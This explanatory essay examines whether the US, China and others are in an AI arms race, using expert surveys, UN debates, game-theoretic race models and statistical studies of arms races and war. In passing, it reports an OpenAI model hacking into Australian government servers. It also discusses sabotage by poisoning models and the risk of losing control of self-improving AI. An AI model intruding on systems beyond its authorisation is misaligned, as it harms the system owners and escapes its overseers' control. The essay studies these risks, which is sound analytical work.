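# AI arms races between the United States, China, Russia, North Korea and Iran: the argument and the evidence

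## The argument and its terms

An arms race is a competition in which rival states build up military power quickly, each in response to the other. Since the mid-2010s, many researchers, officials and company heads have warned that artificial intelligence (AI) has started a new one. They usually mean a race between the United States and China, with Russia some way behind. Analysts dispute whether "arms race" is the right term, partly because AI is not a weapon in itself. The same kind of software can sort holiday photographs, pick out a tank in a drone's video or find a dissident in a crowd.

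The warning rests on an argument that few of its supporters spell out in full. Taken apart, it makes five claims:

1. States compete for an advantage in AI, because they expect the leader to gain power over the rest.
2. They accept no common limits on what they build or how they use it.
3. Competition makes each of them give up safety and ethical restraint that it would otherwise have kept.
4. This raises the risk of war.
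5. The records of China and Russia show what unrestrained states do with AI. China uses it to control its own population, and Russia uses it to spread disinformation (false or misleading material spread on purpose) in other countries' elections.

The first four claims form a chain, and the third is the easiest to take for granted. Because it is a causal claim, establishing it requires evidence that a state uses AI more ruthlessly than it would have without a rival, not just evidence that it uses AI ruthlessly.

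Claim 5 is separate from the chain. A government may watch its citizens because it fears them, whatever its neighbours are doing, and neither surveillance nor election propaganda is a war, so proving claim 5 would show nothing about claim 4. The examples are also selective. The United States has a large military AI programme, and GZERO Media's *How US adversaries are messing with the election* reported that in 2024 American intelligence officials named Iran alongside China and Russia among the states using AI to influence the US election, with Russia the most active. A fair test would ask the same questions about the United States, North Korea and Iran as about China and Russia.

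### Weapons, software and fear

"Military AI" covers several technologies with different risks. An autonomous weapon, once switched on, selects and attacks targets without further human action, such as a drone that patrols a stretch of road, finds a truck and dives on it. A decision-support system is software that proposes targets or plans, which a person then approves or rejects. The difference between the two can shrink in practice, because an officer with ten seconds for each of a hundred proposals may do little more than press a key. That is why diplomats argue so much about human control, the requirement that a person makes, or can stop, a decision to use force. States disagree on how to interpret this requirement.

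A language model is an AI system, trained on text, that can write, answer questions and carry out tasks. It is not itself a weapon, but a staff officer can use it to summarise intelligence or draft options in a crisis, and a propagandist can use it to write a thousand posts in a foreign language.

Shared limits are rules on AI that rival states all accept, whether by treaty, joint statement or common practice. A rule that one state sets for itself is not a shared limit, however strict. States can accept shared limits without first agreeing on ethics, although the term many writers use, "shared ethical constraints", suggests otherwise. The United States and the Soviet Union, for example, agreed on very little and still signed treaties that capped their missiles.

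The fourth claim needs a mechanism, since many states compete without fighting. The usual one is the security dilemma, in which steps one state takes to defend itself make others feel less safe, so they arm too. Suppose two states face each other across a strait and neither wants the other's land. The first buys armed drones to guard its coast. The second can count the drones on satellite images but can't tell what they are for, because drones that can sink a landing force can also protect one. Its planners assume the worst and order their own fleet. The first state sees this and, fearing that its drones could be destroyed on the ground, gives its officers less time to approve an attack. The second does the same. A few years later, both have spent a great deal of money, each has a more dangerous neighbour, and their officers have minutes rather than hours to recognise a false alarm.

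An AI arms race could lead to war even if no state is aggressive or stupid. One way is escalation, an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict, after an incident that neither side intended. Another is preventive war, which a state starts now because it expects to be weaker later.

AI probably makes the dilemma worse in one respect. A satellite can photograph a drone but not its software, and the owner may be able to change overnight whether the drone waits for a human's approval. The second state therefore has little reason to believe even a sincere promise about human control.

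Some officials have treated the uncertainty as useful. At the end of 2015 the Pentagon requested $12 to $15 billion for AI and autonomous weaponry in its 2017 budget, as Conn reported in *Is an AI Arms Race Inevitable?* (2017). Robert Work, then the deputy defence secretary, said that the technologies were meant to keep a military edge over China and Russia, and that he wanted competitors "to wonder what's behind the black curtain". This secrecy may deter an attack, but it also gives rival planners a reason to assume the worst.

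### Who has made the argument

AI researchers began making this argument publicly early on. In 2015 Toby Walsh, a professor at UNSW Australia, led an open letter calling for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, and by 2017 more than 20,000 people had signed it. The Asilomar AI Principles, 23 guidelines for the field, say that an arms race in such weapons "should be avoided". Conn collected researchers' reactions to that line for the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The article contains claim 3 in its simplest form: many people fear that countries with lower safety standards could quickly pull ahead. Walsh added that the first weapons in such a race would use "stupid AI" that couldn't tell combatants from civilians.

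These people are experts on what the machines can do, but they have less authority on how governments behave. The most useful comment in the article is a doubt about the principle itself, from Dan Weld of the University of Washington. He pointed out that a race involves two sides, and that each will blame the other, deny that it is racing and keep making its own weapons more accurate. He could not see what force the principle would then have.

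The most famous sentence in the debate comes from a talk Vladimir Putin gave in September 2017 to open the Russian school year. "Whoever becomes the leader in this sphere will become the ruler of the world," he said of AI, in the translation that Meyer quoted in *Vladimir Putin Says Whoever Leads in Artificial Intelligence Will Rule the World* (2017). The rest of the talk does not fit well with the common reading of this sentence as a declaration of intent. Putin also called it "strongly undesirable" for anyone to win a monopoly, and promised that Russia, if it led, would share its know-how with the entire world, as it did with nuclear technology, though that promise may be worth little. The remark supports claim 1, that a head of state expected leadership in AI to bring power, but it is not evidence of what Russia then built.

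It did frighten people, and fear drives a security dilemma. Within days the entrepreneur Elon Musk replied on Twitter that competition between nations for AI superiority was the "most likely cause of WW3", as quoted in IBTimes UK's *'The cause of World War 3'*. He went from claim 1 to claim 4 without giving any of the steps between them.

Nine years later, in September 2026, President Donald Trump made Putin's point when he declared that whoever wins the race for AI will gain a decisive global advantage, according to *Whoever wins AI race will dominate the world* (Innocent, 2026). That month, the writer Cory Alpert raised a version of claim 4 in which no government chooses war. Alpert asked in The Straits Times' *US v China* (2026) what would happen if an AI system started a war that no one wanted. The question was prompted by news that an OpenAI model had hacked into Australian government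 servers, which broke while China's president Xi Jinping was visiting Washington. A similar intrusion would be far more dangerous if the servers belonged to a rival's armed forces and the rival took it for a deliberate attack.

### The Pew and Elon canvassing of 2020

*Experts Doubt Ethical AI Design Will Be Broadly Adopted as the Norm*, published by the Pew Research Center in 2021, gives a fuller record of how experts reason about the argument. Pew, an American research organisation, and Elon University's Imagining the Internet Center conducted the survey online between 30 June and 27 July 2020. They chose which technologists, business and policy leaders, researchers and activists to invite, and 602 people answered at least one question.

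The main question was whether, by 2030, most of the AI systems used by organisations of all sorts would employ "ethical principles focused primarily on the public good". Of those who answered, 68% said no and 32% said yes.

It would be wrong to quote the 68% as expert support for the arms-race argument. The sample was not random, and Pew warns that the results represent only the people who replied. A more serious problem is that the question does not mention war, weapons or rival states. The 68% includes everyone who answered no, whether they were thinking about credit scores and advertising or feared a Chinese drone fleet. The canvassing also took place in the first summer of the pandemic, more than two years before ChatGPT.

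The written answers are more useful. The Pew Research Center sorted the worries in them into four themes, one of which is that global competition, especially between China and the United States, will matter more to the development of AI than any ethical issue. *Worries about developments in AI*, the chapter that prints these answers, attributes the theme to "a number of these respondents" and gives no count, so the answers show how people arrive at the five claims but not how many experts hold them.

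On claim 2, the economist J. Scott Marcus wrote that no consensus is possible while most AI investment takes place in the United States and China. Kathleen Carley of Carnegie Mellon University expected both sides in international conflicts to use AI and thought they were unlikely to follow the same ethical frameworks. Carley may well be right, but the missile treaties suggest that countries with different ethical frameworks can still agree on a limit.

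Alexandra Samuel, a technology writer, gave the clearest account of claim 3. Samuel wrote that without serious, enforceable international agreements, "we face an almost inevitable race to the bottom". Samuel's reasoning is that companies will build whatever makes the most money, and only national rules can stop them. But each government fears that acting alone would put its own companies at a disadvantage, so no government acts.

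This argument is about commerce and needs some adapting before it applies to armies. A company can profit from a product that harms other people. An army gains much less from an unreliable weapon, which may fail in battle or hit its own troops. Commanders therefore have a selfish reason to want at least some kinds of safety, but that reason doesn't extend to protecting civilians on the other side. If competition weakens restraint in military AI, it will probably weaken protections for those civilians more than it weakens reliability.

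Charles Ess of the University of Oslo raised a different possibility, predicting that Google and its neighbours in Silicon Valley would go on fighting off regulation "in the name of having to succeed in the global competition with China". On this account the rivalry is partly an excuse that companies give publicly for opposing rules they never wanted. Outsiders would struggle to tell whether fear of Chinese competition is a company's real reason for opposing regulation.

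Claim 5 appears in several answers. Mark Perkins, an information professional, expected other countries to follow China's example in using citizens' data for surveillance and population control. Adam Clayton Powell III of the University of Southern California said the governments of China and Russia will want to control AI within their borders for "self-preservation". If Powell is right, their conduct at home is poor evidence for claim 3, since they would behave the same way without a foreign rival. Alf Rehn of the University of Southern Denmark, one of the few to question the framing, wrote that a Chinese "ethical AI" might well produce different results from a British one without either being better.

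### Two conclusions from the same premises

Some people who accept most of the five claims conclude that states should agree on limits, while others conclude that their own state must win.

Speakers argued for both conclusions at the United Nations in September 2026. On the 22nd Trump told the General Assembly that the United States totally rejects any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). The next day Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI, who head two of the companies in the race, asked the Security Council for roughly what Trump had rejected. Both said that countries must set safeguards, as Borenstein and Peltz reported in *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council* (2026). Amodei wanted an agreement not to let AI build biological weapons, and ways to verify what each country's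 models can do. Altman's proposals included common standards for measuring capabilities and a rapid system for reporting AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, answered that worries about control were no reason to pause development or to "constrain it with new global governance structure".

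The two camps agree on claim 1 but disagree about claim 2. Those who want limits think diplomacy can change the current lack of them, while those who want to win tend to treat it as permanent because they expect a rival to refuse to sign an agreement, or to sign and cheat. Brad Templeton, a former chair of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, told Pew in 2020 that giving up AI development "just means the AIs of the future are built by others", meaning one's rivals. In the same canvassing, Sam Adams, a researcher at RTI International who had spent 24 years at IBM, compared universal access to AI with mutually assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which neither side dares to strike first.

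The problem with "we must win" is that it applies equally to every government. If it is sound advice for Washington, it is also sound advice for Beijing, and claim 2 then comes true largely because both governments believed it. The case for limits also has a weakness, because it advises all states together while each state has to decide alone. A state that keeps a promise its rival secretly breaks may end up worse off than if it had never signed, which is why verification matters so much in Amodei's proposal.

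Governments do not fit neatly into the two camps. The US administration rejected global rules, but shortly before Xi's visit its Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Washington and Beijing had discussed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents. At the Security Council, China's ambassador called for solidarity and cooperation, while Russia's deputy ambassador wanted human control over AI but said that each state should decide on the controls for itself. Both statements come from *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, a Chinese-language report by 尚 and 谭 (2026) for Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency. A government gives up almost nothing by making such speeches, but it does give something up by holding back, and how much depends on the size of its lead, the resources needed to make its systems safe and how well it can see what the other side is doing.

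## Formal models of states racing to build AI

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. In a game-theoretic model of an AI race, the author decides what each state can do and how much it values each outcome, then works out what a state with those preferences would choose. The model contains no data about any government. It can show that claim 3, that competition erodes safety, follows from a few assumptions, but not that they fit the US or Chinese government. Researchers have measured very few of these assumptions.

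### The prisoner's dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma, two states, A and B, each choose once whether to restrain their AI programmes or to race, without seeing the other's choice. The payoffs below are illustrative. A's payoff is listed first, and higher numbers are better.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If A expects B to hold back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If A expects B to race, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by holding back. A therefore races whatever it expects B to do, and B reasons the same way. They end up with 2 each, when they could have had 3 each if both had held back. Game theorists call this outcome a Nash equilibrium because neither state can do better by changing only its own choice.

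Alexandra Samuel's "race to the bottom" is the same trap. The trap depends on the order of the payoffs, above all on the 4 for racing against a restrained rival. Suppose racing risks an accident that would hurt the racer too, reducing that payoff to 2.5. Mutual restraint then becomes a second equilibrium, because a state that trusts its rival to hold back does best by holding back too. Calling the AI race a prisoner's dilemma is therefore a claim about what governments want, which needs evidence.

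The assumption that states interact only once also affects the result. Real states deal with each other year after year, and a state that expects its rival to punish it next year has a reason to show restraint this year, provided the rival can see what it is doing.

### Racing to the Precipice

The prisoner's dilemma treats the two states as equals with two options each. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models competitors who can start ahead or behind and who choose how careful to be. The competitors in the paper are teams developing AI, but a team can represent a state.

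Each team has a capability c, which it can't change, and picks a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster, whoever causes it, at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

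Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, and let Δ be the leader's head start. If the leader picks s, the follower can overtake only by choosing a safety level below s − Δ. Its AI would then succeed with a probability just under s − Δ, so that is also what overtaking is worth to it. If it stays behind, it gets 1 − e whenever the leader's AI works, which is worth s(1 − e). The follower therefore stays behind as long as

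s(1 − e) ≥ s − Δ,

which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without making it worthwhile for the follower to overtake, so it chooses s = Δ/e, or total safety if its lead is at least as large as e. In one formula, s = min(1, Δ/e), which is the result that Armstrong and colleagues give.

With a lead of 0.3 and maximum enmity, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3 and the risk of disaster is 70%. If enmity (e) falls to 0.5 while the technology and the lead stay the same, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6 and the risk drops to 40%. Two teams that are exactly level take no precautions if there is any enmity between them.

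In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, the risk of disaster usually rises when teams know more about each other's capabilities or their own. Each team's capability is drawn at random between 0 and µ, where a larger µ means that skill counts for more and cutting corners for less. For two teams with enmity e = 1 and µ = 2, the formulas give no risk of disaster if nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. The risk is 33% if each team knows only its own capability and 42% if every team knows both. A team that knows neither capability can't tell whether cutting corners would change the result, while a leader that can see a rival close behind knows that it would. Total ignorance is always safest, though when enmity and µ are both low, full knowledge can be safer than knowing only one's own capability.

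This result is only weak evidence against arms control, which relies on states monitoring each other. Teams in the model can use information only to decide how much safety to give up. They can't sign an agreement, verify it or punish violations. An inspector could also, in principle, report on a rival's safety precautions without revealing how capable its AI is.

Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could agree to avoid a race to the bottom, but they do not calculate the effect of a shared rule. The following calculation extends their model. Suppose inspectors can hold both teams to a safety level of at least 0.5, with Δ = 0.3 and e = 1 as before. Without the rule, the follower drops its precautions to zero, and the leader can choose no more than 0.3 if it is to win. With the rule, the follower can't catch up by going below 0.5, so the leader can choose 0.8 (strictly, slightly less),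 well above the minimum, and still win. The risk of disaster falls from 70% to 20%.

If the same rule binds only the leader, the risk rises to 80%, because the leader cannot go below 0.5 and a follower that picks just under 0.2 wins. A follower that signed the agreement and secretly broke it would produce the same result, so in this model a minimum helps only if it is enforced.

All these figures depend on enmity and on the assumption that each unit of safety reduces capability by one unit. Nobody has measured either. The assumption probably overstates the loss for weapons that have to work reliably, and is about right for precautions that protect only other people. The lead is easier to estimate, at least in months. Wildeford and Delaney estimate in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that China was about six months behind the United States in 2025. But turning six months into a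 value of Δ would require knowing how many months a country gains by skipping its safety work.

### How a race could lead to war

In that model, the disaster is an owner's own AI project going wrong, and the model does not include military forces. It therefore supports claim 3 but is not evidence for or against claim 4. One way a race can lead to war is through preventive war, which can happen because nobody can enforce a promise made by a state that is about to become much stronger.

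Suppose states A and B compete for influence worth 100 in total, none of which either can hand over in advance. B is stronger today and would have a 60% chance of winning a war. A is about to finish an AI system that will cut B's chance to 20% next year. A war would reduce each side's payoff by 10, whoever wins. If they bargain peacefully, each gets a share equal to its chance of winning a war.

If B attacks now, it expects 60 − 10 = 50. If it waits, it expects 20, so it attacks. Both states would do better with a deal in which A promised B 55 next year. A would keep 45, compared with the 40 − 10 = 30 it expects from a war now. But next year A could break the promise and expect 80 − 10 = 70 even if it had to fight. B foresees this, so the two states fight even though neither has misjudged anything.

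B attacks only if it would lose more by waiting than from the damage of a war. A shift of 5 percentage points would be too small, and so would the 40-point shift if war did 50 points of damage to each side, as a nuclear war easily might.

Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, applies the problem of promises to AI. Delaney finds it hard to imagine anything the United States could say or do before it became dominant that would bind it afterwards, when international pressure would no longer work. One possible exception is a rule built into American AI systems that forbids them to help overthrow foreign governments and requires them to block any successor system without the same rule. Delaney thinks the United States might be reluctant to restrict itself that much.

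Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that states have started preventive wars before, but they see reasons to doubt that AI would cause one soon. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) as science fiction. An attack might fail to destroy the rival's programme, and both the United States and China have nuclear weapons. But they note that Washington risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. They think an attack would become more likely if a rival's AI systems were clearly improving themselves quickly. A large share of the world's advanced chips also comes from Taiwan, over which the two powers already risk war.

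The science-fiction point has weakened since September 2026, when the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI asked the Security Council for safeguards. It is harder to say how large the shift in power would be. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear arsenals even from a superintelligence. If he is right, B has much less to fear than the example assumes. But no one can test this yet, and B would act on what it believed, so mistaken fear could lead to the same war.

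### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) start from the same fear and argue that it could be a source of stability. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then headed the data company Scale AI. They expect a state to sabotage a rival's AI project before it can produce superintelligence and give the rival dominance. If every major power can do this to the others, a bid for dominance is likely to fail, and states have less reason to try. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

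*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes how sabotage could begin quietly, with cyberattacks and the poisoning of models, and escalate to the destruction of data centres or chip supply chains. Hendrycks and Khoja, in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), argue that AI systems designing their own successors without human researchers should trigger a response. They say such projects are vulnerable today because advanced AI needs huge data centres that give off too much heat to hide easily underground.

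In the example of A and B, sabotage gives B an alternative to war. If sabotage always works and reduces B's payoff from 60 to 55, B has no reason to attack, which is worth only 50. But if B has time for only one move, sabotage must work at least 87.5% of the time to beat attacking.

Wildeford and Delaney doubt that it would be nearly as reliable, since a state can rebuild a data centre or move the work elsewhere. They also point out that a nuclear launch is unmistakable, whereas AI improves gradually, so the leading state could advance in small steps, none of which seemed worth a confrontation. The saboteur would also be taking a risk, because the United States said in its 2018 nuclear posture review that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons.

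Hendrycks and Khoja reply that critics are judging sabotage by the standards of nuclear retaliation. A saboteur acts first, so it doesn't need an arsenal that survives an attack, and the threat of sabotage can work even if nobody can prove who carried out the sabotage. They add that vague warnings can deter too. American generals have indicated that they would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear force, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has brought down the US power grid. This reply answers part of the criticism, but staying anonymous makes it harder to send the warnings that are supposed to keep the escalation ladder stable. A saboteur that identifies itself can warn its rival clearly but invites retaliation.

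Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, raised an objection that is harder to answer. A state loses its programme whether it stops the work itself or a rival sabotages it, so the threat of sabotage gives it little reason to stop. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that even a determined state would have to spend heavily on protecting its data centres and might choose less dangerous methods. If so, sabotage would work more by slowing rivals down than by deterring them.

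The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of advanced AI, compared the proposal with the standard conditions for deterrence. These include a clearly communicated red line and a credible commitment to respond when someone crosses it. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* concludes that the proposal does not meet these conditions in its current form. David Abecassis of MIRI also argued that AI systems improving themselves might reach superintelligence within days or weeks, too fast for a rival to react, while Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections suggest this would take months to years.

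Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, worry that if AI projects become able to resist hackers and covert agents, the only threat left will be a missile strike. They call that situation dangerously unstable.

The evidence for the proposal comes mostly from attacks on nuclear programmes. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* cites Allied sabotage in Nazi Germany, American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran, and American cyber sabotage in North Korea. These cases show that states sabotage each other's most important projects. They are much weaker evidence about the United States and China, because Germany and Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, and North Korea built nuclear weapons despite the sabotage.

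Delaney estimates a 70% chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If so, Delaney gives a 60% chance that China would sabotage American AI enough to delay it by six months or more, and then a 60% chance that the United States would back down. Together, these estimates imply about a 25% chance that all three would happen. They are one analyst's guesses, but they show that even if each step is likely, sabotage may still be unlikely to keep the peace.

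Rehman's co-authors, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, would rather make states less vulnerable. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, think the race is driven by the belief that whoever first builds artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most mental work) will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. They want to deter conflict by making the systems around AI more resilient. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, combines resilience with mutual restraint as an alternative to threats of preventive war. These plans are in tension with deterrence by sabotage, which needs AI projects to stay easy to attack. Delaney notes that a government that favoured such deterrence might even choose not to adopt the highest level of cybersecurity.

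### When a pause is in a state's own interest

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that the race may not be a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which a voluntary halt looks hopeless. Two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be built safely.

Their model has two states, each of which either races or pauses. A state gets 1 if it wins safely and 1 − W if its rival does, where W is the winner's advantage. If the winner loses control of its AI, both states get −C. The main change from Armstrong and colleagues' model is that C can be greater than zero. The earlier model in effect set C to zero, so a catastrophe was never worse than the victory of a fully hated rival.

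A state that pauses has a safety level s of 1. A state that races has s = 0.85, which means a 15% risk of catastrophe if it wins. The chance of winning depends on the capability gap Δ and on σ, which Roussel and colleagues call technological uncertainty. When both states make the same choice, the leader wins with probability P = 1/(1 + exp(−Δ/σ)). Racing against a rival that has paused brings an additional advantage of B = (1 − s)/σ. The leader prefers to pause, if its rival also pauses, when

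C ≥ [W/(1 − s)] × [1 − exp(−B)] × (1 − P) − 1.

It prefers to pause even if its rival races when

C ≥ [sW/(1 − s)] × [exp(B) − 1] × (1 − P) − 1.

For the follower, P replaces 1 − P. With the states level, W = 1 and σ = 0.1, the thresholds are 1.59 and 8.86. Here are the payoffs that the formulas give one of the states for three values of C:

| C | Both pause | It races, rival pauses | It pauses, rival races | Both race |
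|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.06 | 0.28 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.20 | −0.31 | −0.18 |
| 10 | 0.50 | −0.53 | −1.04 | −1.08 |

At C = 1 the game is again a prisoner's dilemma. At C = 4 each state prefers to pause if the other pauses and to race if the other races, so the outcome depends on whether each trusts the other to pause. At C = 10 a state is better off pausing whatever its rival does, because the danger added by a second racer would outweigh the influence that state would gain by racing.

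An unequal race can turn out worse than an equal one. Under the formulas, a leader that is ahead by 0.2 pauses at any C above 1.35, even if the follower races. The follower keeps racing until C reaches 3.56, even if the leader has paused. At C = 2, the leader therefore pauses while the follower, the more reckless of the two, keeps racing.

The thresholds fall if winning matters less or luck matters more. For equal states, raising σ to 0.2 lowers them to 0.76 and 2.16. σ measures how much luck decides the winner, since one of the two states always wins in the formulas, although Roussel and colleagues describe it as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible. A bigger simplification is that a pause removes all risk. A real moratorium might leave some, which would make pausing less attractive than it is in the table.

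None of the inputs is directly measured. Roussel and colleagues base the 15% on surveys of AI researchers, in which between 38% and 51% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of a disaster on this scale. If the risk were 5%, the threshold for pausing alongside a rival would rise from 1.59 to 2.93. For C, they have only indirect evidence that concern is growing, such as American polls, open letters, Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and the safety summits of 2023 and 2024. Donald Trump revoked that order in January 2025. Polls of Americans are also weak evidence of how Xi Jinping weighs a catastrophe against an American victory, which the model requires as an input.

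### Whether the states are racing at all

Rendall and colleagues set out three dangers of a race to superintelligence without using a formal model. The first is losing the race, since at most one state can win. The second is war. Besides the risk of preventive attack, automation would leave leaders less time to decide in a crisis, and both sides might expect to win a war because nobody can count AI capabilities as they count missiles. The third is loss of control, because states in a hurry spend less time and money on safety. *Racing to the Precipice* describes the same danger.

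Most usefully, they question whether the race exists. They find that China, at least in public, is not obviously talking or acting as if it were trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story of such a race "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". In 2024 a commission of the US Congress recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to get to artificial general intelligence first. But the US government has repeatedly loosened its limits on selling advanced chips to China, which a government in an all-out race would not be expected to do.

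There is some evidence on the other side. Roussel and colleagues report that Eddie Wu, the head of the Chinese company Alibaba, announced a plan to work towards superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. This is a company's plan rather than a government's, but public statements can hide a secret programme, so the question remains open. The answer matters greatly in the models, because a state that wrongly believes its rival is racing may start the race itself. At C = 4 in the table, two states that would both rather pause will race if each expects the other to race.

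Rendall and colleagues recommend that states share solutions to the problem of controlling AI, since no state gains if its rival loses control of a superintelligence. A state could do this without waiting for a treaty. The United States did something similar during the Cold War, when it shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. In the model in *Racing to the Precipice*, sharing would mean that safety precautions slowed both teams less, so a team that was behind would gain less by skipping them. It is hard, however, to find safety methods that don't also make a rival's AI more capable.

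## Past arms races and war, and whether AI fits the pattern

A model can show how an arms race might end in war, but not how often arms races do. The political scientist Samuel Huntington's 1958 essay *Arms Races* contrasted two incompatible sayings, that whoever wants peace should prepare for war and that arms races inevitably lead to war. Later statistical work supports neither claim.

### Counting the disputes that became wars

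In *Arms Races and Escalation* (1979), Michael Wallace examined 99 serious disputes between major powers to see which became wars. To decide whether an arms race had come before a dispute, he fitted a smooth curve to each power's military spending, worked out how fast spending was rising, and multiplied the two powers' rates. A high score was meant to indicate that both had been arming quickly. Of the 28 disputes that followed an arms race, 23 (82%) became wars, compared with 3 (4%) of the other 71, a very large difference by the standards of political science.

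Much of Wallace's result came from his method. He multiplied the two states' growth rates, so a buildup by only one of them could count as a race. For example, growth of 50% a year on one side and 2% on the other gives the same score as 10% on both. Wallace also split disputes among several powers into pairs, so a single crisis in which two allies fight three others counts as six wars. The world wars supplied much of his evidence this way. James Morrow raised another problem in a 1989 passage that *Literature Review* (2011) reprints. Wallace looked for arms races only before serious disputes, so a race that never led to one could not appear in his data.

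In *Arms Races and Escalation* (1983), Paul Diehl tried to replicate the result with major-power disputes from 1816 to 1970. He counted a race only if both sides' average spending growth passed a threshold over a set period, and he did not split disputes into pairs of countries. Only 3 of the 12 disputes that followed a mutual buildup became wars. He still did not find the relationship after controlling for differences between the two centuries and for one-sided buildups.

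Diehl also reported that almost 77% of the wars had no arms race before them. This is weak evidence against a link between arms races and war, since most disputes of any kind had no arms race before them either. It is more useful to compare rates. In one version of the count, 3 of 13 disputes after a buildup became wars (23%), against 9 of 73 others (12%). With so few wars, a gap of that size would appear by chance about three times in ten, so the data are compatible both with no effect and with arms races doubling the risk. Mike Horn, using another threshold, found in 1984 that as many as 9 of 15 six-year races ended in war.

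Susan Sample (1997), in *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation*, tested the competing measures of arms buildups on the competing lists of disputes. She found a positive and statistically significant link between mutual buildups and escalation to war in every combination, and removing the disputed world-war pairs changed little. In one combination, 14 of 53 disputes after a mutual buildup became wars (26%), compared with 17 of the 204 other disputes (8%). Many of the races that Wallace and Diehl had classed as peaceful were between countries that went to war with each other within five years. For example, a dispute that ended without war in 1938 counted as a race without a war, even if the same two states were fighting in 1940.

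The danger from arms races is real but much smaller than Wallace thought. A dispute after a buildup was about three times as likely to become a war as a dispute without one, but roughly three-quarters of the disputes after a buildup did not become wars.

### Whether the arming causes the war

States buy weapons when they expect to need them, so arms races can be followed by war more often even if the weapons don't cause it. Suppose there are 1,000 pairs of states, of which 200 are enemies and 800 get on fairly well. Half of the enemy pairs and 5% of the others will go to war, whatever weapons they buy. If 80% of the enemy pairs and 10% of the others arm against each other, 84 of the 240 pairs that arm will go to war (35%), compared with 56 of the 760 that do not (7%). That gap is wider than Sample's, although weapons cause none of the wars in this example.

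The remedy is to compare states that were equally hostile to begin with, and researchers have tried this in several ways. *Military Buildups, War, and Realpolitik* (Sample, 1998) controlled for what the dispute was about, the two states' history of disputes, how heavy their defence spending was and the balance of power between them. Mutual buildups still made war more likely.

Gibler, Rider and Hutchison (2005), in *Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles*, studied only strategic rivals, pairs of states whose leaders already regarded each other as enemies, between 1816 and 1993. They listed arms races whether or not a dispute followed, so a race that frightened both sides into keeping the peace would count as evidence for deterrence. This answers Morrow's complaint. They also modelled the start of a dispute separately from its growth into war, in case general hostility explained both. They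 found that arms races were associated with more disputes and more wars, and found no sign of deterrence.

This is the best statistical evidence for claim 4, that competition raises the risk of war. It does not remove the problem, because hostility also rises and falls within a rivalry. The usual coding treats Greece and the Ottoman Empire (later Turkey) as strategic rivals from 1827 to 1930, but their governments were unlikely to have been equally afraid throughout. Nioutsikos, Travlos and Daskalopoulou, who study the two countries, use "arms race" only for a mutual buildup that each side is known to pursue because of the other. Spending figures alone cannot show this, since two states may rearm in the same years because of a third country or a new technology.

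The naval race between Greece and the Ottoman Empire is an example in which the motives are known. After the Greek navy beat the Ottoman navy in the First Balkan War of 1912–13, the Ottomans contracted for two dreadnoughts, the most powerful battleships of the day. Greece ordered its own, but they would arrive later, so the Greek prime minister and chief of staff began to consider attacking before the Ottoman ships came. The attack never happened because the First World War broke out and Britain seized the ships. The Ottoman purchase had given Greece a motive for preventive war, but a dataset would record at most an arms buildup that didn't lead to war. Nioutsikos and colleagues note that some datasets find no buildup at any point in the rivalry. Such errors could hide a causal effect of arming on war as easily as they could create the appearance of one.

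In *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate*, a reply to Sample, Crescenzi and Diehl (1998) argued that researchers should find out whether the correlation between arms races and war is direct, indirect or spurious, not only whether it exists. This is still broadly what the research lacks.

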